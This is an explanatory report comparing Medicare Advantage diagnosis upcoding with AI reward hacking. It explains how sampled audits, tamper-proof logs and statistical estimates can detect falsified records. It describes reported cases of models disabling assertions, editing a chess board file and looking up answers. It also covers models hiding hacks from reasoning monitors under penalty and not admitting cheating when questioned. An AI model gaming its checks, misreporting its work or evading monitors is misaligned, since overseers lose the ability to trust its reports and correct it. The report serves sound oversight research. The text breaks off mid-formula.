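# Detecting and Deterring AI Gaming of Records Through Sampled Audits

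## How records can be gamed by those they judge

In a sampled audit, an auditor closely examines a few records picked at random from a set too large to examine in full. Such audits are common where people earn money or grades on paperwork they fill in themselves. AI developers now face a similar problem, because they train and grade models on test results, work reports and written reasoning, all of which a model can often alter. A sampled audit is meant to show how much of the record is false and, by scaling up the penalty to cover the unchecked records, to make falsifying it unprofitable.

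Two cases show the problem. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, the government pays an insurer more for a member with more recorded diagnoses, and the insurer supplies the diagnoses. Similarly, a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs on its own) earns a reward when tests pass, and can often change the tests or write the report about them.

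### One diagnosis, from the visit to the payment

Medicare Advantage covered about 34.9 million people in 2025. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects payments of $615 billion to Medicare Advantage plans in 2026. Traditional or "fee-for-service" Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while Medicare Advantage pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and a local benchmark. The risk score is 1.0 for the average person in fee-for-service Medicare and higher for people likely to cost more, so that insurers have less reason to avoid the sick.

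A doctor who sees an 80-year-old man with diabetes writes the diagnosis in his chart and puts a code for it on the claim to the insurer. The insurer passes the code to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme. CMS sorts codes into groups of conditions with similar treatment costs, and each group adds a set amount to the man's risk score for the following year. In MedPAC's worked example for 2022, his age and sex add $6,726 to the yearly payment and uncomplicated diabetes adds $1,284, for a total of $8,010. A further code for vascular disease adds $3,620, which raises the payment by 45 percent to $11,630. The extra money covers a real expected cost only if he has the disease.

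CMS counts a code only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, and the patient's medical record supports it. A computer can check the source of the code in the data that insurers submit. Checking that the medical record supports the code takes a trained reader, and CMS has so far done this for few members.

Upcoding means reporting more diagnoses or services, or more serious ones, than the facts support. It can happen at several stages. Some insurers send doctors a form listing conditions they suspect a patient has, and pay for each completed form or each code. Sometimes the code overstates how serious the condition is. Federal inspectors examined acute stroke codes that appeared on one doctor's record for a patient but on no hospital record, and found that 96 percent were wrong. The correct code was generally "history of stroke", which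 does not increase the payment.

Other codes come from health risk assessments, which sometimes rely on what patients report about themselves, and from chart reviews, in which an insurer's staff reread medical charts for diagnoses missing from the claims. MedPAC attributes about $34 billion of 2023 payments to diagnoses that came only from these two sources. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, gives an example at current rates in which a chart review adds morbid obesity to the diagnoses of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, raising the yearly payment to his insurer from $10,943 to $12,911.

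That added diagnosis may be true, but several lawsuits allege that insurers use chart reviews to find new codes and not to verify the ones they have already submitted. A review that only adds codes will inflate the record even if every reviewer is honest, because the old errors stay in. This is optimization against documentation, which means shaping a record to score well whether or not it is true.

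Some of the difference in coding comes from under-reporting by fee-for-service doctors, who have little financial reason to record every condition, so not all the extra codes are false. MedPAC calls the whole difference "coding intensity" and treats it separately from overpayment. Coding intensity includes true diagnoses that a fee-for-service doctor would have left out, which are properly payable. Unsupported diagnoses that are equally common in both programmes are overpayments, but they don't affect coding intensity. Nobody knows how much coding intensity and overpayment overlap.

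The government's main remedy has been a uniform discount, with CMS cutting every Medicare Advantage risk score by 5.9 percent, the legal minimum. MedPAC projects that coding intensity will still add $22 billion to payments in 2026. The discount also unfairly penalizes some insurers. About half of the organizations in MedPAC's 2024 analysis, with 16 percent of members, coded less intensively than the discount corrects for and lost money as a result. An audit could at least distinguish careful insurers from careless ones.

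CMS (2026) also proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, those not tied to a specific visit, starting in 2027. It has since finalized the rule, with an exception for members who switch insurers. By KFF's count, unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and insurers may respond by putting more effort into linking reviews to visits.

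### A coding agent and its tests

A developer cannot read every software fix that an agent produces, so a program runs tests and counts a pass as a success. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, points out that the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, but the grading function measures only whether the tests pass. In 2025 its staff searched the logs of their past evaluations for models that had exploited this kind of gap between goal and test.

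OpenAI's o4-mini was working on a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when a condition does not hold. The issue description suggested removing duplicate entries, but the model disabled the assertion instead, and its submission passed. On a security task, GPT-4o was supposed to hang a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. GPT-5, given a hacking puzzle, found a published walkthrough online, searched the text for the answer and submitted it.

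Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings, call the lookup "solution contamination" and the other two "grader gaming". Grader gaming is more similar to upcoding. CAISI's *Background* to the findings also says that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's understanding. Medicare similarly requires an insurer to return the payment for an unsupported diagnosis whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

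Those were evaluations of finished models, where a false pass misleads the people who read the score. In training, a false pass also changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-reward attempts more likely and the behavior in low-reward attempts less likely. Because the procedure uses only the reward, if rewriting the test scores as high as fixing the bug, training reinforces both.

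In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two environments where a model can game the record used to judge it. In one, the model can write its own test function, which the grader runs. In the other, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, but it can replace the target with the result of its own expression. After 80 training steps without any audit in the first environment, 24 percent of the model's attempts passed the grader but failed the real tests.

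A written report can mislead in the same way. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to set up existing software. The runs were reported as successful, but the tests had passed only because the agents had made their own replacements for missing components.

### Terms for both cases

A record is anything written down that determines the score or reward for work, such as a diagnosis code, a test result or a completion report. The quick check is a fast test applied to every output. An audit is a more reliable check that takes more resources and is applied to selected outputs. Machine-learning papers call these the weak and the strong verifier. Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the check without doing the intended task, and a hack is a single output that passes the quick check but fails the task.

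Extrapolation applies the error in a sample to the whole population. If a tenth of the money in a random sample of payments lacks support, the auditor estimates that a tenth of the money in all the payments does too, and may ask for that much back.

| | Medicare Advantage | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Diagnosis codes | Test results, reports of finished work |
| What it decides | Next year's payment | Reward in training, score in an evaluation |
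| Cheap check | Does the code come from an eligible visit? | Do the tests pass? |
| Audit | A reviewer compares the code with the chart | A fuller test suite, or a review of what the agent did |

### Whether, how much, and whether audits help

Whether gaming occurs is the easiest question to settle, since one confirmed case is enough. CAISI's cases involve older models, but newer ones behave similarly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tests of more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat.

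The amount of gaming is hard to measure, and the published rates are lower bounds. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3 percent of logs on one set of hacking puzzles and 4.8 percent on a set of tasks about known software flaws. On a benchmark of real software bugs, disabled checks accounted for 0.2 percent and looked-up code for 0.1 percent. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several AI reviewers scored each log, and that the results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then validated the successful cases, which removed false alarms but could not recover cases the reviewers had missed.

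The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating in the AISI tests at 14.1 percent. That figure includes failed attempts, so it does not show that cheating has grown since CAISI's review. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. For instance, models edited the test files on the software benchmark but gained nothing, because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

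According to MedPAC, federal inspectors found that medical records did not support 70 percent of the Medicare Advantage diagnoses they audited. The inspectors had deliberately chosen high-risk diagnoses, so the audits prove that unsupported diagnoses occur, but the figure cannot be used to estimate how common they are across Medicare Advantage. That would require a representative sample.

Whether an audit reduces gaming is the hardest of these questions to answer, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the audit. Error rates can fall for other reasons. MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage risk scores were 17 percent above those of comparable fee-for-service patients in 2023, and projects that the gap will be 10 percent in 2026. It attributes the decline mainly to a new payment formula, which dropped or reduced the value of the diagnoses that insurers coded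 most aggressively. With AI models, a drop in detected hacks may mean either that there are fewer hacks or that they are harder to detect.

### Where an insurer and a model differ

The incentive is much the same in both cases. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations resemble reward functions, since they set measurable outcomes and thresholds and leave much of their purpose unstated. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, then trained a model to score well under the old rules. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes without being told to look for them. Sampling the same model repeatedly without any training found 54 percent, which makes the result a little less striking. Unlike an unsupported diagnosis, the strategies also stayed within the letter of the rules.

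A penalty works differently on the two. An insurer employs people who can weigh the money a doubtful code brings in against the chance and cost of an audit, so the threat of a penalty may change what they do before any audit takes place. Insurers can also challenge audit rules in court. Humana sued over the federal audit rule, and a court struck it down in September 2025. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports a new attempt by CMS that November.

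Audit penalties change a model in training whether or not the model has any information about audits or reasons about them. In one of the environments that Li and colleagues used, a program that passes the tests earns a reward of 3.5, but a hack that the audit catches gets −2.5 instead. The training step uses that number to change the model. A hack that escapes the audit keeps its 3.5, and training can reinforce it no matter how severe the penalty is for hacks that are caught.

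The developer can set that penalty without meeting a legal standard or facing an appeal. But appeals help correct auditors' mistakes. An insurer can defend a sound diagnosis by producing the patient's chart. When an audit wrongly marks a correct program as a hack, nobody objects, and training pushes the model away from honest work. Li and colleagues assume a reliable audit, so their design depends on such mistakes being rare.

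Questioning the party under audit is also less useful when that party is a model. Medicare Advantage executives sign a statement that their diagnosis data are accurate, and the government can hold them to it. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. An auditor therefore has to examine what the model did, because the model's account of its work is also a record that the model wrote.

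## Choosing a check the model cannot write itself

Every audit compares the record with something else, and the auditor must first choose what to compare it with. An auditor can check a diagnosis code against the doctor's notes, a hospital's records or the patient in person. For a coding agent, the options range from reading the agent's own report to running the software. Looking more closely at what is already on file usually takes the least work. Training a model produces a huge record, and an auditor might hope to find hacks in it.

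### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that there is no general way to find a check's errors from the training record. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automatic check decides the reward. In their setup, a quick check gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The training record includes every prompt, answer and reward, the model's parameters, the probability of each answer, and anything an observer could compute from these.

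Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up a list of payments. Answer A adds every entry, while answer B drops repeated amounts first. Both pass because the tests contain no repeated amounts. The right answer depends on facts about the payments that the tests don't cover.

| What is true of the payments | Answer A | Answer B | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list never contains repeats | Right | Right | 1 and 1 |
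| Repeated amounts are separate payments | Right | Hack | 1 and 1 |
| Repeated amounts are import errors | Hack | Right | 1 and 1 |

If we train the same model three times, once under each row, with the same random choices, it produces the same first answer each time. The tests give that answer the same reward, and training makes the same update. The second answer is therefore the same too, as is every later one, so all three runs leave identical records.

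By Proposition 4.1, an alarm that uses only the record must go off equally often whether the list never contains repeats (no hacks) or the repeats are separate payments (B is a hack). Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, so if it goes off in 90 percent of runs with hacks, it also goes off in 90 percent of clean runs. A longer record does not help, because the extra entries are also identical in both cases.

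In Proposition 4.2, the monitor starts with the information that hacks exist, which rules out the first row. It still has to label answer A, and any label it gives is correct in only one of the two remaining cases. If it guesses at random, its error probabilities in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

Proposition 4.3 rules out any guarantee of reducing hacks without knowing which answers are hacks. The developer wants *p*<sub>H</sub>, the probability that the model produces a hack, to fall without a fall in *p*<sub>G</sub>, the probability of a correct answer. If repeats are separate payments, B must become rarer and A must not. If they are import errors, A and B switch roles. A controller that sees only the record makes the same change in both cases, so it fails in at least one.

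A common safeguard, which penalizes a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, has the same limitation. Suppose the earlier version gave the correct answer half the time and training has since raised that to 80 percent. If the tests reward a hack as much as the correct answer, only the penalty affects which one the model learns to give, and it pulls the model back towards 50 percent. The penalty does limit how much hacking can increase, because the probability of a hack cannot differ from the earlier version's by more than √(*K*/2), where *K* measures how far the two models' answers diverge. At *K* = 0.02, that is ten percentage points. This guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the earlier version rarely hacked.

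The proofs assume that the quick check accepts every correct answer, that the check, the correct answers and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that neither training nor the monitor receives any other information about correctness. The results still hold without the first assumption, because dropping it only adds more possibilities for the monitor to tell apart. They concern guarantees across every possibility the quick check allows, so a particular monitor may still do well on a particular task.

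The truth about the payments never enters the training loop, so a general-purpose alarm cannot rely on reward curves or the model's internal updates alone. A monitor with outside knowledge avoids the obstacle in the proofs, though it can still fail if it is mistaken about the task. An accountant who knows that customers often pay the same amount twice can rule out the last row of the table and see that B is wrong. Similarly, the reviewers who caught o4-mini disabling an assertion knew that this does not fix a bug. Audits supply such knowledge one answer at a time, and Moya and colleagues feed it back into training as a correction.

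### Ranking the checks

The table below starts with the checks that a model can shape most easily. The order is a judgment, and a badly built check can belong several places closer to the top.

| Check | How the model can shape it | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own summary | Writes all of it | Almost nothing | Anything the model omits or misdescribes |
| Written reasoning | Writes all of it, usually while working | Reading time | Steps the model never writes down |
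| Logs it can edit | Can change or delete entries | Storage and reading time | Anything altered before the auditor looks |
| Logs it cannot edit | Chooses its actions, but not the entries | A separate logging system, plus reading time | Actions outside the log, and whether the result is right |
| Held-out tests | Can only guess at them, unless they leak | Writing tests and replacing leaked ones | Inputs that no test covers |
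| Re-execution in a clean copy | Controls only the work it hands over | Computing power and set-up time | Faults that the rerun does not trigger |
| Direct observation of the result | Has to change the result itself | Often expert time, sometimes a long wait | How the model got there |

A log is not independent evidence if the model being audited can edit it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against an engine it could not beat. The model never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of runs. Ward describes it editing the file that stored the board. An auditor who later opened that file would have seen the board as the model had altered it.

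Locking a log helps most if it happens before anyone knows which entries the auditor will examine. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes such a scheme for AI providers' bills, which charge by the token, a small piece of text. The provider's settlement for a request becomes final on a ledger before the auditor uses fresh random numbers to decide whether to examine that request, so the provider cannot correct only the records it knows will be audited. The auditor also uses records that the customer kept. The average extra computing time per request is the audit rate multiplied by the time it takes to generate proofs. For example, if proofs take 50 seconds and 2 percent of requests are audited, the average is one second per request. Locking prevents later changes but does not correct entries that were false when the provider wrote them.

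Held-out tests are harder to game because the model cannot see them, but they have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that the unit tests in MBPP and HumanEval, two well-known sets of short programming problems, have limited coverage. If a developer lets a model keep trying until something passes, the wrong answers that the tests accept limit the results, no matter how much computing power is used. Tests also stop being hidden once someone publishes the answers, as happened when GPT-5 found a walkthrough online.

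Rerunning the work in a clean copy defeats a class of tricks, including the edits to test files that gained models nothing in CAISI's review. But if an agent has made its own replacements for missing components and the auditor copies them along with the code, the copy isn't clean and the work will falsely pass again.

Direct observation comes last in the table because a model can hardly fake a working product to someone who is using it, but observation can still mislead. Anyone watching the server that GPT-4o flooded with random data would have seen it stop responding, as the task required. Only a log of the model's actions would have shown that GPT-4o had used the wrong method. When the method matters, an auditor needs both direct observation and a log of the model's actions.

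### How a penalty spoils written reasoning

Written reasoning is one of the weaker checks in the table, but developers rely on it heavily because it is easy to read and models often discuss a shortcut openly before taking it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that the text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In its investigations, Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously and compares similar runs to see what changes the behaviour. That comparison matters most when there is little other evidence. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

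Google came across a further problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

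An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had more than halved. If the features of the solutions are a fair proxy for hacks, a rough calculation suggests that silent hacks about quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Hacking-related terms fell much more than that, which would mean the model also became less explicit about the hacks it did mention. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

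Suppose passing earns 1, a hack always passes, honest work passes 40 percent of the time, and mentioning a hack incurs a penalty of 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.2 for an openly discussed hack, 0.4 for honest work and 1 for a silent hack. The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but silent cheating earns more than either. Before the penalty, the model's reasoning was useful as evidence because mentioning a hack didn't reduce its reward.

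OpenAI had seen something similar in deliberate experiments in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light pressure on the reasoning produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but too much pressure led agents to hide their intentions and continue to hack at a significant rate. It is also hard to tell when the pressure has become too strong. The paper suggests that developers may have to forgo strong pressure on the reasoning and accept the drawbacks. Google likewise cites its accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

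Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when the reward never evaluates that reasoning directly. Newer models may also need less written reasoning. TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, the model can do more without any written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. In the same piece, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

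### Medical records as an imperfect standard

Medicare's audits also compare one record with another. Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), the federal audit programme for Medicare Advantage, checks the diagnosis codes that insurers submit against patients' medical records. This is better than checking the codes alone, because clinicians, rather than insurers, usually write the medical records. But insurers can influence what clinicians write. A doctor who fills in an insurer's form listing suspected conditions may copy one into the patient's record, which then supports the insurer's code.

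A RADV reviewer decides whether the chart documents a diagnosis, not whether the patient has it. The reviewer can count heart failure as an error when a patient has it but her doctor wrote a careless note, and as correct when the note clearly states it but the patient doesn't have it. The audit therefore measures the number of unsupported codes, which may be lower or higher than the number of false diagnoses.

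A false diagnosis from a health risk assessment, which often takes place in the patient's home, can pass an audit. Suppose a man tells a visiting clinician that he was once diagnosed with vascular disease, and the clinician records it as a current condition without examining his circulation. An auditor who compares the code with the note will find that they match. Chart reviews have a related weakness, since the new codes come from the same charts that an auditor would later consult, so an error in the chart makes both the code and the audit wrong. The new federal rule that ties chart reviews to a specific visit establishes where a diagnosis came from, but not whether it is true.

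Software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note could make records more or less accurate. It may capture real conditions that a hurried doctor would leave out. But if it also suggests billing codes and words the note to support them, comparing the codes with the note tests little more than whether the software is consistent, because both come from the same source. An auditor would learn more from the recording of the visit, if anyone has kept it.

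The federal inspectors who examined stroke codes checked them against evidence from outside the doctor's office. An acute stroke normally puts a person in hospital, so a code with no matching hospital record was suspicious, and usually turned out to be wrong. Prescriptions, laboratory results and later treatment can help check other diagnoses in the same way. Collecting this evidence takes more work than reading one chart, and for some true diagnoses it doesn't exist.

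### Errors in the audit

A check that the audited party cannot alter can still be wrong. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A check that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones leaves 70 percent of the signal, still in the right direction. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them.

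Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checks. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. A check that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepted answers did lasting damage. A check that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and improvement stalled. When the check accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

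The average error rate did not predict which of these would happen. In one comparison, errors on both sides of the true answer caused only a plateau, while lopsided errors at a lower rate caused a collapse. Real checks on harder tasks may behave differently, but the finding also applies to audits. Once caught hacks earn less reward in training, the model can learn to exploit whatever the audit regularly misses. An auditor therefore needs to know which answers the audit gets wrong, as well as how many.

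An audit's worst errors are the ones it shares with the routine check, because the audit exists to catch wrong answers that the check accepts. Suppose the routine check accepts 200 of 1,000 wrong answers, and the audit would miss 100 of the 1,000. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the audit misses about 20 of the 200 accepted answers, or 10 percent. If all 100 of its misses fall among those 200, it misses half of them, even though it catches 90 percent of wrong answers overall.

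Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how much a checker's errors cluster in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Across nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers that a small model gave to mathematics problems, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such answers carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. The clustering was strong for answers containing fractions or square roots and almost absent for those with units.

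Xin points out that some of it may just reflect hard prompts. The study also looked at one checker marking several answers, so it doesn't measure errors shared between a cheap check and an audit. Xin cites a closer comparison by Kohli, in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes because the judges made the same mistakes on the same items. Repeating a single check has the same problem. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) observes that if the same failure affects every repeat, the extra calls add cost but no evidence.

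Combining different checks helps, but less than it would if the checks were independent. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a simulation in which four checks with separate blind spots cut the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40, compared with about 0.24 predicted under independence. The four checks also lowered the rate of errors reaching users from 0.25 to 0.14. Error-free audits of a random 40 percent of items lowered it only to 0.22, because most of the audits went to items that the cheap check already judged correctly. Random audits are therefore inefficient for catching individual errors, but a random sample can still be used to estimate how common errors are.

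An auditor can look for blind spots before relying on an audit. Earlier work by Xin rewrote known correct answers in forms guaranteed to have the same value, so any rejection had to be the checker's mistake. On identical inputs, the four checkers' results differed by as much as 41.3 percentage points. To look for false acceptances, an auditor can plant known hacks among the outputs and count how many the audit catches. These hacks should already have passed the quick check, because only those are left for a real audit to find.

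## Drawing the sample and estimating the total

An auditor with a reliable check still has to decide which records to examine and how to estimate what the rest contain. Suppose a company's AI agents filed 50,000 task reports last quarter, each marking a job as finished, and the quick check accepted all of them. The company can rerun the work behind only 400 reports, so it picks 400 at random and finds that 16 are false.

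Each audited report represents 125 reports, so the obvious estimate is 16 × 125, or 2,000 false reports. This is sound if the company drew the sample properly, but a different sample of 400 could easily have given an estimate of 1,500 or 2,500.

### From a list to a draw

The auditor starts with a complete list of the population, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A sample represents only the reports that could have been selected, so the estimate doesn't cover any that the list omits, such as reports on abandoned tasks or reports on a second server. An agent that can remove a report from the list can keep it from being audited. The auditor should therefore compare the length of the list with a count that the agents don't control, such as the number of tasks the company assigned.

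The auditor next chooses the unit to draw. Here it is one report, but it could be one agent or one day's work. A larger unit gives reviewers more context. For example, someone who reads a whole day's reports may notice the same test log attached to three different tasks. But larger units take longer to audit, so the auditor can audit fewer of them. Each unit must appear on the list exactly once, because a report listed three times has three chances of being drawn.

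The auditor then saves a copy of all 50,000 reports, numbers them and generates 400 different random numbers. As in the billing scheme described earlier, the auditor has to save the copy before drawing the sample. Taking every 125th report would be simpler, but an agent could predict the selection, and the sample can misrepresent the full set if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval.

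Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the sample. That helps in a dispute, but it means the seed must stay unknown until the records are final. The auditor shouldn't choose the seed freely either, since they could try different seeds until one produced a convenient sample. One solution is to announce the method in advance and take the seed from a later public event, such as a lottery draw.

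The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), whose staff audit Medicare Advantage insurers, uses a free program called RAT-STATS for this. It generates the random numbers from a seed and later calculates the estimate and its margin of error from the audit results. An insurer that doubts the arithmetic can download the program and repeat both steps.

After drawing the sample, the auditor has to examine every report in it. Replacing a job that takes days to rerun with an easier one can bias the estimate, because agents may fake difficult jobs most often. Stopping early because the results already look bad, or good, also biases the estimate.

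Some evidence will be missing, and the auditor needs to decide how to treat it before seeing any results. Suppose the logs for 8 more of the 400 reports had disappeared. Dropping those reports leaves 16 false out of 392, for an estimated total of 2,041. Counting them as false gives 24 out of 400, for an estimated total of 3,000. Dropping them would also make it possible to hide a false report by deleting its log. A sensible rule counts missing evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping it. If the auditor's own storage failed, dropping the reports is fairer, although the estimate then depends on the assumption that they resembled the rest.

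This matters a lot in Medicare Advantage. Healthcare Dive reported that when HHS OIG audited the insurer Coventry, in many cases the company could not find any documentation for the diagnosis.

### From 16 false reports to a range

Let *N* be the number of reports on the list, *n* the number audited and *x* the number found false. The estimated rate and total are:

*p* = *x* / *n* = 16 / 400 = 4 percent

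*T* = *N* × *p* = 50,000 × 0.04 = 2,000

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another:

*SE* = *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 50,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 490

If the estimates follow a bell curve, 90 percent of them fall within 1.645 standard errors of the true total. A two-sided 90 percent confidence interval therefore runs from *T* − 1.645 × *SE* to *T* + 1.645 × *SE*, or about 1,194 to 2,806. If the company repeated the sampling many times, about 5 percent of the samples would give a lower limit above the true total, and another 5 percent would give an upper limit below it.

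HHS OIG usually bases its refund recommendations on the lower limit of this interval, which is why its reports say that an insurer received "at least" a certain sum. In the example, the company would act as if there were 1,194 false reports, not 2,000. This protects the audited party from an unlucky draw. It also means that a smaller sample gives the auditor a lower figure, as the table shows for three samples that all find a 4 percent rate.

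| Reports audited | Found false | Estimated total | Standard error | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2,000 | 980 | 388 |
| 400 | 16 | 2,000 | 490 | 1,194 |
| 1,600 | 64 | 2,000 | 245 | 1,597 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits. Population size makes little difference. A full calculation multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), because a sample that covers much of the list leaves less to estimate, but here that only lowers it from 490 to 488. A sample of 400 from five million reports would estimate the rate almost as precisely as this one.

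The bell curve approximation is less accurate when errors are rare. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count, puts the lower limit at about 1,260. The simpler formula slightly favors the agents in this case.

Neither calculation allows for mistakes in the audit itself. The confidence interval covers only the chance variation in which reports are drawn. If the audit wrongly marks 1 percent of true reports as false, about 4 of the 16 findings will be mistakes, adding about 500 reports to the estimated total. A larger sample would not correct this, because the number of mistakes would grow in proportion to the sample.

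### What 400 audits can miss

Some faults are serious but rare. If a fault is present in a fraction *f* of reports, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 percent of reports have a fault, 400 audits have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 0.1 percent, or 50 of the 50,000 reports, the chance falls to about 33 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take almost 3,000 audits. If the fault were the omission of something as damaging as a deleted customer database, the company would do better to search all 50,000 logs automatically for that event.

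Even if the auditor finds no false reports among 400, hundreds may remain among the reports not sampled. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate of false reports compatible with that result is the value of *f* that makes (1 − *f*)<sup>400</sup> equal to 0.05. That is about 0.75 percent, or roughly 375 false reports. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size.

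The limit is much looser for any one part of the population. If the 400 reports come equally from ten kinds of task, each kind has only 40 audits. If the 40 audits of database jobs find no faking, for example, the agent could still be faking about 7 percent of all its database jobs.

### Four ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every report has the same chance of selection. An auditor who already has some information about the reports can often do better by giving some of them a higher chance.

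| Design | How the auditor draws | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every report has an equal chance | An unbiased picture with no prior information | Spends most audits on sound reports |
| Stratified | Divides the list into groups and samples each one | Groups with different error rates or sizes | Needs a separate weight for each group |
| Size-weighted | Gives a report a chance in proportion to its recorded value | Estimating money | Rarely reaches items recorded as too small |
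| Risk-targeted | Samples only from a group that looks suspicious | Finding many errors quickly | Covers nothing outside the group |

Suppose that 5,000 of the reports concern long tasks and 45,000 concern short ones. Unknown to the auditor, 22 percent of the long-task reports are false but only 2 percent of the short-task ones. That makes 1,100 false reports about long tasks and 900 about short ones, again 2,000 in all. The auditor stratifies, drawing 100 long-task reports and 300 short-task ones, and a typical sample contains 22 and 6 false reports respectively. The estimate scales up each group separately:

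*T* = 5,000 × 22/100 + 45,000 × 6/300 = 1,100 + 900 = 2,000

Summing the two groups' squared standard errors and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 419, compared with 490 for the simple random sample. The lower limit rises from 1,194 to 1,311 with the same number of audits. Auditing one long-task report for every three short-task reports is close to the best possible split here. The ideal number of audits for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a group should get more audits if it is larger or if its *p* is closer to one half. The auditor does not know the true values of *p* beforehand, but can reasonably use last quarter's results instead.

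Stratifying can also lead to a bad mistake if the estimate ignores the groups. Someone who pooled all 400 sampled reports would find 28 false ones, conclude that 7 percent of all reports were false, and estimate a total of 3,500. Long-task reports make up a much larger share of the sample than of the population, and the calculation has to correct for that.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians, does this for any design in which the auditor can calculate each report's chance of selection:

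*T* = sum of (*y<sub>i</sub>* / *π<sub>i</sub>*) over the sampled reports

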